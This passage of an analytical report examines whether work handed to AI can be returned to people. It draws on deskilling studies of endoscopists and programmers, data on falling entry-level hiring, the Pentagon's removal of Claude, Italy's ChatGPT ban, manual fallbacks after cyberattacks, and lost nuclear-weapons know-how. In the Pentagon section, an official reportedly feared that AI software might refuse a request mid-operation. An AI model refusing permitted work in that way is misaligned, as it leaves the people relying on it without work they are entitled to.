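| Detection before AI | 28.4% of 795 | 28.3% of 1,075 | 31.9% of 678 |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% of 734 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 39.5% of 651 |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Odds ratio, later against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

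An odds ratio below 1 means that detection became less likely. Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The inexperienced doctors' unaided detection rate ended more than four points higher, but nearly all of that rise comes from a change in who did the examinations. It is therefore little evidence that the doctors learned from the AI. Those who were already good at finding polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase, while three of the others did only 14, 17 and 25. If every doctor had kept the same detection rate as at the start, the group's rate would still have risen from 31.9% to 35.8%.

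### Why the results may differ

Pedersen and colleagues consider timing the most important explanation. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, but the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who is used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less carefully on an AI-free day, then start searching carefully again once the markers are gone for good. If so, the loss is real but easy to reverse. The experienced Norwegians' last-phase examinations came on average about four months after their examinations with AI, so a dip lasting two or three weeks would hardly affect their results.

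The difference could also come from what the studies measured. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size, confirmed in a laboratory, while Pedersen and colleagues relied on the doctors' own estimates of size and ignored anything smaller than 5 millimetres. Doctors who became worse only at spotting tiny growths would show a decline in Poland and none in Norway. The Polish results fit this explanation, because doctors there found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before.

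The amount of AI use is a less promising explanation. The experienced Norwegians each performed about 180 colonoscopies with AI. The Polish doctors averaged only 39 in the months analysed, though they also used AI in examinations that the analysis left out. If using AI gradually reduced skill, the Norwegians should have lost more.

The two studies also had different patients. The Norwegian study included people with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps, and the Polish study excluded them. In the inexperienced Norwegian group, the share of such patients fell from 26% to 15% between the first phase and the last. Both teams adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for those that had been recorded.

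The results may conflict less than they seem. If AI had exactly the same effect on experienced doctors in both countries, estimates as far apart as 0.69 and 0.93 would turn up about 7% of the time. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two.

The Norwegian results make a large, lasting loss unlikely among experienced doctors who use AI for a few months, at least for polyps of 5 millimetres or more. They do not rule out a loss that is small, brief or takes years to develop. The fall in detection in the Polish study is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have several causes other than AI. Sánchez's review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), rates the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirmation.

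*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. The study found no decline in doctors' adenoma detection in the rooms without AI. But doctors may have improved over those three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss of skill.

A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, though differences between the patients in the two sets of rooms might also explain the gap. Either way, the usual detection rate could stay steady while doctors got better or worse at finding invasive cancers.

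For now, a hospital can give up this kind of AI quite easily. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried it for three months, saw no improvement in detection and stopped using it. The unit's doctors were still doing the colonoscopies themselves, so they had no work to take back from the AI.

### Programmers who would rather not go back

Programmers can hand over much more of their work than these doctors did, and some no longer want to do it themselves. METR, the organization that assessed Anthropic's research speed, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. It started a second experiment that August with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. The programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI.

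In February 2026, METR reported that the results were unreliable because so many programmers were avoiding work without AI. More of them refused to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

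Pay may explain part of this, because METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks programmers' higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it did not test this by varying the pay. The question matters to employers because, if programmers demand a higher wage to work without AI, the reversal cost includes the extra pay and the cost of replacing anyone who leaves.

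Programmers may also be reluctant to work without AI because it is slow, even if they can still do it as well as ever. Among the ten returning programmers in METR's study, AI now cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, though the uncertainty is large enough to include no saving. METR's timings cannot establish whether programmers have lost skill, because AI saves more time both when it improves and when people get worse at working without it.

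Suppose a task took ten hours by hand in early 2025, and therefore 11.9 hours with AI. If the AI had not improved since, the task would now have to take 14.5 hours by hand for AI to save 18%. Coding tools improved a great deal in 2025, so better AI is a much more likely explanation for most of the change than programmers becoming slower without it. But the data would not show a smaller slowdown, say from ten hours by hand to 11. METR is considering experiments with fixed tasks, which could detect one if the same people did comparable tasks without AI every year.

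### How junior work trains senior staff

The Polish doctors learned their work long before they had AI, but trainees may start with it. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* that never-skilling is a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling, because trainees who rely on AI too early may never learn to reason through a case themselves.

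This is expert opinion, with little data to test it. Oettl and colleagues are otherwise optimistic, and cite trainee radiologists who made fewer errors scoring X-rays when they used AI. That result does not show how well the trainees would score X-rays without AI.

The results for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors come closer to testing whether using AI hinders learning. After adjusting for who did the examinations, their unaided detection barely improved between their first and last phases, which were 17 months apart on average. They might have learned more without AI, but the study had no comparison group of trainees who never used it. They might also have had little left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection levelled off after about 300 colonoscopies.

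Trainees can also miss out on learning because nobody gives them the work. In the claims office, a new handler would start with simple claims, such as a cracked windscreen, while a senior colleague checked the decisions and explained the mistakes. After a few hundred of these, the handler would notice when a claim looked odd and could move on to disputed injuries or suspected fraud. The office had to settle the simple claims anyway, so this work covered much of the cost of training.

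Trainees help pay for their own training by doing simple work, and AI makes that work less valuable. Suppose a trainee costs an insurer $65,000 a year, including a senior colleague's time, and settles simple claims that would otherwise cost $55,000 to handle. The net cost of training is then $10,000 a year. If AI can settle the same claims for $5,000, the trainee saves the insurer only $5,000, and the net cost rises to $60,000 a year, or $180,000 over three years. A rival could then hire the trained handler away by offering a slightly higher salary. Each insurer would rather let another do the training, so the industry may train too few people even if every insurer expects to need them.

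### Fewer jobs for beginners

If employers are making this calculation, jobs for young people should disappear first in the occupations where AI can do the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. For example, a 12% fall in exposed jobs and 5% growth in the others would be a relative decline of 16%. Employment of experienced workers remained stable.

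The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace people's work instead of assisting it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company that froze all hiring because of high interest rates would not produce this result. The effect remained when they left out technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic. Their method is less able to rule out other causes that affected junior office jobs in particular, such as employers in many industries having hired too many young programmers in 2021.

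In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment company Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to compare 321 occupations. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth was 6.7% lower in occupations that used AI heavily.

The two employment results are compatible. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, losing 16% of them reduces total employment by only 1.3%, which a study of whole occupations could easily miss. The results on pay are harder to reconcile, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer people. Edlich and Slok found the largest wage effects among low-paid service workers, which suggests that something besides AI was holding those wages down.

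*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report from November 2026, gives a larger figure. It finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. The report says the missing workers have not lost their jobs: "They're not being hired in the first place." The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, wrote the report with RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. RAISE US's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

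White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The remaining 800,000 or so of the 1.5 million is growth that the old trend predicted but that has not happened. That second figure depends on whether the trend would have continued without AI, which nobody can observe.

The report offers two other explanations, higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The timing supports them, since April 2023 was less than six months after ChatGPT's release and probably too early for AI to have replaced much hiring. But firms that had hired too many people would need to shrink only until they were back on trend, so over-hiring alone explains the fall better than it explains a level 1.5 million below the trend. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) describes another report,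 which concluded that AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

Job advertisements are more direct evidence of AI's effect, though the change is small. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. An average share of 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

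None of these figures measures skill. Some of the young people who were not hired may learn similar work elsewhere, and some who were hired may learn little because AI does the simple tasks. But it is harder for an industry to reverse course if it shrinks by not hiring than if it shrinks by dismissing experienced staff, because experienced staff could relearn the work faster than beginners could learn it.

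The size of the eventual shortage depends mostly on how long the decline lasts. The ages 22 to 25 make up about a tenth of a 40-year working life. If AI kept 16% of workers that age out of an occupation and hiring then recovered, the occupation would later have about 1.6% fewer experienced people. If every later group of beginners were also 16% smaller, the shortfall would grow towards 16% over four decades. Employers would notice little at first, because the beginners missing in 2026 would not have been running claims teams until 2040.

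## What happened when systems were suddenly withdrawn

Hiring figures are only indirect evidence that an industry is losing the ability to work without AI. A sudden withdrawal tests this more directly, because people have to do the work the next day without the system. Governments have occasionally ordered organizations to stop using an AI product, but breakdowns and cyberattacks have disabled older kinds of automation much more often, usually without notice.

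### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to lift its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products at once. He gave the Pentagon six months to stop, because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies allowed to operate in classified settings (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*).

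Claude's main task was to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and summarize them, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. Human analysts could hardly have kept up that pace without many more colleagues, but the removal order did not require them to. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead promised a transition to a better service.

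Many users did not want to switch. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, contractors and officials called Claude better than the alternatives, and one contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still building automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Others were considering how to remove Claude so that they could bring it back quickly. These choices are reasonable for people who think a ban is temporary, but they leave an organization less prepared if the ban is permanent.

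Early estimates suggested the removal would be slow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months.

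Replacing the model itself takes only minutes, as Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains. It takes longer for staff to disconnect each integration separately and for the new model to pass the security reviews required to run on a classified network. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build some of the workflows in Maven, its intelligence and targeting platform, and one of Reuters' sources expected the company to have to rebuild parts of the software.

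Users also had to relearn how to check the output. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that operators learn a model's typical mistakes by trial and error. She worried that after the change they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. So even switching suppliers can make people worse at supervising AI for a while.

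Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a memo of 9 July in which the Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to report every use. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application depends on Anthropic. A company that wanted to return the work to people would have to do the same search.

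The deadline for the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products moved twice. The original order implied an end date of 27 August. A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave components 180 days, until 2 September, and an almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the count, moving the date to 29 September. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that an official told the BBC on 5 October that the department had stopped using the products, six days after the last deadline and more than a month after the first.

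Officials and outside sources disagree about when Maven stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former officials and contractors, said the military was still using Claude in late September, and Genbeta reports that Claude was still in Maven at that time. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had replaced the main model earlier but left some workflows on Claude. Michael also had a reason to make the removal look easy, and the former officials may have had outdated information.

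### Another supplier took over

Almost all the work that left Claude went to other AI models, so the removal changed the supplier but did not reverse the handover to AI. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

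Delegation may even have grown during the removal. One official told Vincent that staff could no longer bring in a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted staff to learn to use the tools, but a rule like this also reduces how often they practise working without AI.

An official told Reuters that staff were using programs such as Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's former tasks by hand, including searching large datasets. This shows some people could still do the work, but Reuters gives no figures for how much of it they did, how well or for how long.

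The new suppliers limited the loss, though users disagreed about its size. Michael said that people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official was comparing whole working environments, not just models, since GenAI.mil had no agents and no access to the user's inbox.

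Michael had become alarmed after the American raid on Venezuela in January that the software might fail or refuse a request during a similar operation and put troops at risk, he recalled in an interview reported by Fortune (2026). He later said that relying on one model had been a mistake, and his remedy was to buy several. This protects the military if one supplier fails or falls out with the government, but much less if every model has the same fault or the network they all depend on goes down.

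By the official account, the switch took a little over seven months under heavy political pressure. A return to human analysis might have been faster or slower, because the Pentagon would have had to find and train analysts instead of certifying new models.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later. No government had arranged a replacement, so programmers who used ChatGPT had to find their own ways to keep working.

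In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They measured output by releases, which usually require someone to have written and debugged the code. The two groups had followed similar patterns in the days before Italy banned ChatGPT. Italian output fell by around 50% relative to the other countries over the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. The ban had almost no effect on activities for which ChatGPT is useless, such as adding a member to a project, so it is less likely that the drop happened because Italian programmers were not working.

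If output halved for two days and then returned to normal, the programmers lost about one day's work. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a sharp rise in the use of tools for getting around internet restrictions, so many programmers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT rather than by learning to work without it. The ban also did not cover GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, so some had a legal substitute. Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people from using AI even in a small, directly supervised experiment, so a national ban was unlikely to work much better.

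The fall itself is uncertain. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the same ban again, using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. They measured the quality of work as well as the quantity, and found no general drop. Less experienced users produced more and better work for a short time after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The larger study is better evidence about programmers as a whole, and it suggests that the halving in the first study applies at most to some kinds of user and output.

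Neither study provides much evidence about lost skill, because ChatGPT had been available for only four months and anyone who had been programming for a year or more had learned without it. A ban today would affect people who have delegated far more of their work for far longer, including some who have never programmed without AI.

### Four returns to manual work

Failures of older automation are closer to a real reversal, because often no other machine could take over and people had to do the work. In December 2015, hackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled equipment that the companies needed to close the breakers from their control rooms, so the companies sent crews to the substations to close them by hand. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*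 (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016) describes how this restored power within hours, long before the companies could repair their control systems.

In March 2019, ransomware locked the files on thousands of computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, which refused to pay to unlock them. Its smelters kept running with more manual control, but many of the plants that shape the metal slowed or stopped. According to the BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019), retired workers returned to some sites to show colleagues how to run the lines without computers.

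Ransomware also forced the University of Vermont Medical Center to work on paper in October 2020. Doctors and nurses could still examine and treat patients, but they could no longer look up in the electronic records what each patient was taking or what treatment came next. Cancer patients had some of the most serious delays, because chemotherapy follows detailed plans that the hospital stored electronically.

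In September 2025, ransomware hit software from Collins Aerospace that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. The attack disrupted airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. Staff wrote out boarding passes and baggage labels by hand. Heathrow kept most flights running, partly because some airlines had a backup system, but Brussels asked airlines to cancel about half the departures planned for the following Monday.

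| | Time to restore service | Time until the systems returned | Who knew the manual method | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Up to about 6 hours | More than two months for full control | Substation crews | About 225,000 customers without power |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | 70–80% of output at most metal-shaping plants after a week | Weeks or longer | Experienced and retired workers | About £45m |
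| Vermont hospital, 2020 | Reduced service throughout | Nearly four weeks for patient records | Mostly older staff | More than $50m and delayed treatment |
| European airports, 2025 | Reduced service throughout | From days to more than a week | Check-in staff | Delays and cancelled flights |

The table leaves out harm that is hard to see in a single hospital. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on many American hospitals. Among patients on Medicare (public insurance mainly for older people) who were already in hospital when an attack began, the share who died there rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. Some of these patients may have died because staff were not used to working on paper, but attacks also cut off test results, scans and communications, which would endanger patients even if every doctor had trained on paper.

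### What decided how fast people adapted

Ukraine recovered quickly because the manual method was simple and the equipment still allowed it. The old breakers had handles, and the crews knew when it was safe to use them. If the companies had already replaced those breakers with ones that only a computer could operate, the same crews could have done nothing until the computers worked.

Norsk Hydro's retired workers were valuable because they had done the job before. Experiments on relearning have found that people recover a lapsed skill much faster than they first learned it. A returning worker can also teach several others at once, so one experienced person is more useful in an emergency than on an ordinary shift. The timing also helped, because if the attack had come 20 years later, fewer of these workers would have been alive or fit enough to help.

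The Vermont hospital had fewer staff who had worked on paper. Most American hospitals adopted electronic records between about 2009 and 2015, so by 2020 many younger doctors had never worked any other way. This is a fairly mild form of never-skilling, because a doctor who can treat a patient can quickly learn to fill in a paper order. But practice can't recover a patient's missing drug history, so an up-to-date copy of the most important records, kept outside the main system, would probably have helped the hospital more than regular training with paper forms.

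Skill mattered least at the airports, because check-in staff know how to write a name and a seat number on a card. But writing takes longer than printing. If it takes twice as long and every desk is already busy, an airport can handle only half its passengers. Many organizations employ only enough people to handle their normal workload when the machines are running, so a manual fallback that works in a drill with ten passengers may still fail on a normal morning.

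Outside Ukraine, the organizations gained time by doing less. Airlines cancelled flights, the hospital postponed treatment and Norsk Hydro stopped some production lines. In the reversal condition, this increases the survival time, because the people available can keep a smaller amount of work going for longer. It also shifts some of the losses from a fallback to passengers, patients and customers, so an organization's own accounts can understate the total.

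### Why these cases look easier than a permanent reversal

These failures were all short, and a short outage is a poor test of a fallback. In its first year, the claims office still had 40 capable handlers, and if its AI failed for two weeks, it would build up a backlog of 800 claims. In year five, with six handlers, the backlog would reach 2,160. Both are far below the 15,000 at which the regulator suspends the office's licence. After either outage, the managers could conclude that their fallback had worked. But if the AI were withdrawn permanently in year five, the regulator would suspend the licence long before new handlers were ready.

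People also behave differently when they expect the system back. Staff work extra hours, retired colleagues return to help for a few weeks, and customers put up with delays that would make them switch to a competitor if the delays lasted a year. Managers have no reason to recruit trainees or redesign the work. So the four organizations put much of their effort into repairing the automation, and all of them went back to using it. They showed that people could keep part of a service going for a while, but not that people could take the work back for good.

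Competitive pressure was also weaker. Norsk Hydro lost money while its production lines were stopped, but its customers knew why and could expect normal deliveries to resume. A manufacturer that announced a permanent return to pen and paper would keep paying the higher costs and could not promise customers that normal deliveries would resume.

The machines in these cases also did less analysis than many AI systems do now. The Ukrainian control system opened and closed breakers, the hospital's records stored information, and the check-in software printed passes. People still decided when to restore power and how to treat a patient. Claude was doing part of the analysis itself. If analysts stop reading the underlying reports, paper copies will not restore their judgement. The Pentagon never had to find out how much of that judgement its analysts had kept, because other models were available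 before Claude was fully removed.

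## Historical cases of lost know-how and its rebuilding

The organizations hit by cyberattacks went without their systems for weeks but could expect to get them back. Retired staff helped at one of them. A few industries, by contrast, have had to restart work after a gap of ten years or more, or replace most of their skilled workers at once. The best-documented restarts are in nuclear weapons programs.

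### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In 1995, Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as the physics in textbooks, so the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb is largely wrong. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could say exactly how they do it.

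If nuclear weapons designers died without training successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost. The textbooks would survive, but a country that wanted the bomb again would have to go through something like the original invention.

Mackenzie and Spinardi begin with evidence that the designers of the first atomic bomb badly misjudged the work. Physicists expected producing plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part, and the physicist Edward Teller recalled a colleague advising him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

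Copying the atomic bomb was also slow. In June 1945, the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet designers had Stalin's full support to copy it, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

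Even designers with every necessary skill would have spent much of the four years before the first Soviet test waiting for plutonium, because the country's first reactor for making it started up in June 1948, only 14 months before the test. This weakens the Soviet delay as evidence that missing skills slowed the work. Mackenzie and Spinardi mention the effort that plutonium required, but they cannot say how much of the delay came from missing skills.

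The main objection to their argument is that a crude bomb might be enough. They concede that people willing to take short cuts could perhaps build one reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did. A country that had stopped practising would find it much harder to build a modern warhead. How long it takes to return a task from AI to people similarly depends on how well the task must be done. A claims office that only had to pay for cracked windscreens could return to human work much sooner than one that had to detect fraud.

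Supporters of nuclear disarmament want it to be hard to reverse. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons programme, which also involves its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people. On this view, lost skill alone would not make disarmament permanent.

### The impurity in Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, needed more of it in 2000 to extend the warheads' lives. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, few records remained from production in the 1980s, almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and the plant was gone except for a pilot facility that could make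 small quantities.

NNSA recognized the risk and made a sensible plan to build the new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning, practise in the pilot facility in the meantime, and develop a substitute material. But the plant started about a year late, which halved the time for relearning. Work at the pilot facility stopped in 2003 when NNSA moved the money to other programmes, and only partly made up for the interruption after it resumed. NNSA had also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. In its own review of another warhead programme, NNSA warned that this assumption is often wrong.

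In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for reviving the substitute, and $24 million for keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited.

According to a Los Alamos article recounted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, engineers rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but their material was purer than the original. This was a problem because the warhead needed an impurity that the old purification method had happened to leave in. A later stage of production depended on that impurity, but nobody had recorded or controlled it. Engineers had to revise the new process to put it back.

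Even the original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, although the case is often described as a loss of tacit knowledge when staff retired. They could have made good Fogbank by repeating their usual process, but could not have explained why it worked. Interviewing them all before they left would therefore have missed the impurity's importance, though a chemical analysis of old batches might have revealed it.

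NNSA says it never lost the recipe for FOGBANK. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says it had the usual difficulties of starting a complicated process from scratch, though it accepts that losing experienced staff made this harder. The Center reads GAO's report as blaming poor planning and management at least as much as the lack of trained workers. GAO concludes that NNSA might have avoided the delay by carrying out its own plan, which supports that reading. The $69 million was therefore the combined cost of lost know-how and bad management.

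### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

A pit is the plutonium core that starts the explosion in a nuclear warhead. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado sometimes made more than 1,000 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production*. The plant stopped making them in 1989 because of environmental and regulatory concerns. In 1996, the government assigned pit production to Los Alamos, which was supposed to make pits for the stockpile by 2001 and have the capacity for up to 50 a year by 2005.

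The first pit was certified for the stockpile in 2007. According to NNSA (2007), more than 900 people contributed, and they had to develop and qualify 100 production processes. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008) reports that Los Alamos made 11 pits that year, eight of them good enough for the stockpile. The programme had cost about $1.29 billion since 2001, plus more than $1 billion for supporting work.

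Much more survived than in the Fogbank case. Los Alamos already had a working plutonium building, and its staff had made prototype pits for nuclear tests until the United States stopped testing in 1992. *Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and welding procedures that Rocky Flats left behind. Some Rocky Flats staff moved to Los Alamos, and *Knowledge transfer* (Bartman, 2021) profiles five of them, including David Olivas, who had managed plutonium metalworking at Rocky Flats. He retired from Los Alamos in 2006 and later returned as a contractor, mainly to teach the next generation.

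The documents were most useful to people who remembered what was in them. Los Alamos was planning a $2.5 million test when former Rocky Flats employees recalled that the plant had already done similar experiments. Staff found 29 helpful documents within 20 minutes, and the laboratory spent the money on something else. Coggeshall reports that the archive only partly makes up for the loss of retiring staff, because making pits still takes skill and experience.

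Much of the programme's time and money went on work other than relearning how to make plutonium pits. Los Alamos National Laboratory also had to meet current safety and environmental standards and show, without a nuclear test, that its pits would work. It delivered a pit made with fully qualified processes in 2003, four years before one entered the stockpile. The programme's cost is therefore an upper limit on the cost of having forgotten how to make pits.

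Making a few pits also turned out to be very different from making many. Los Alamos never made more than 11 in a year, about 1% of Rocky Flats' output at its height, and it stopped in 2012 once it had made as many as the government then needed. The law now requires the capacity to make 80 a year by 2030. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for reaching that capacity. Officials had already testified that the 2030 date was impossible. Liang (2026) reports in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* that a second plant, in South Carolina, should be complete in 2035 at a cost of more than $22 billion. In April 2026, the energy secretary told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" producing pits, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*.

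Part of this delay came from Congress's decision in 2006 not to fund a larger plant. Still, the case shows that a small manual fallback may be slow to expand. The claims office can still decide a claim with its six remaining handlers, but it might not be able to reach 1,200 a week soon.

### Missiles and air traffic controllers

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, demand surged for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile that shoots down aircraft. The US military had not ordered new ones for nearly 20 years, though Raytheon, the manufacturer, had kept a small production line running for foreign customers for part of that time.

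Wes Kremer, the president of Raytheon, told Defense One in 2023 that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile, and had taken old test equipment out of storage. Raytheon also had to redesign part of the missile's seeker, which finds the target, because nobody made some of its electronic parts any more. The Army placed an order worth about $625 million in May 2022, and the company expected to deliver the missiles in 2026.

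Air traffic control is a different case because the work never stopped. In August 1981, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers, about 70% of the workforce. Supervisors, military controllers and those who had not joined the strike were able to keep aircraft moving because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cut peak-hour flights at 22 major airports by about half. The FAA expected to restore staffing within two years, but it took closer to ten.

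All the equipment and procedures survived, and the dismissed controllers still had their skills, but the government banned rehiring them until 1993. The recovery was slow mainly because new controllers need years of training, and the remaining experts had to train them while also handling traffic. Roughly 30% or more of the controllers remained, compared with only 10% of the original handlers in the claims office's fifth year.

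| | Time idle | Time to rebuild | Cost | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | About 10 years | About 8 years | $69m overrun, plus the new plant | Few records, a pilot facility, almost no experts |
| Plutonium pits | 7 years before the restart | 11 years to the first certified pit; 80 a year still out of reach | More than $2.2bn in 2001–2007; at least $18bn for 80 a year | Hundreds of boxes of documents, some staff, a plutonium building |
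| Stinger | Nearly 20 years without a new US order | About 4 years expected from order to delivery | Part of a $625m order | The design, test equipment, retired workers |
| Air traffic controllers | None | Closer to 10 years than the planned 2 | No agreed total | All equipment and procedures, about 30% of controllers |

How long a capability sits idle is a poor guide to how long it takes to rebuild. Air traffic control never stopped, yet replacing the controllers took about as long as recreating Fogbank. The bottleneck also differed from case to case. For the Stinger missile it was obsolete parts, for the controllers it was training, and documents helped little with either.

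### How fast an aircraft factory forgets

Researchers can estimate a rate of forgetting from factory records, but not from case histories. In 2000, the economist C. Lanier Benkard published a study of Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner it built from about 1970 to 1984. Manufacturers normally need less labour per aircraft as they build more. But after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, the labour needed per aircraft rose again.

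Benkard explained this by letting the company's experience fade. In his model, experience this month (*E*) equals 96% of last month's experience plus the number of aircraft just built (*q*):

E(this month) = 0.96 × E(last month) + q

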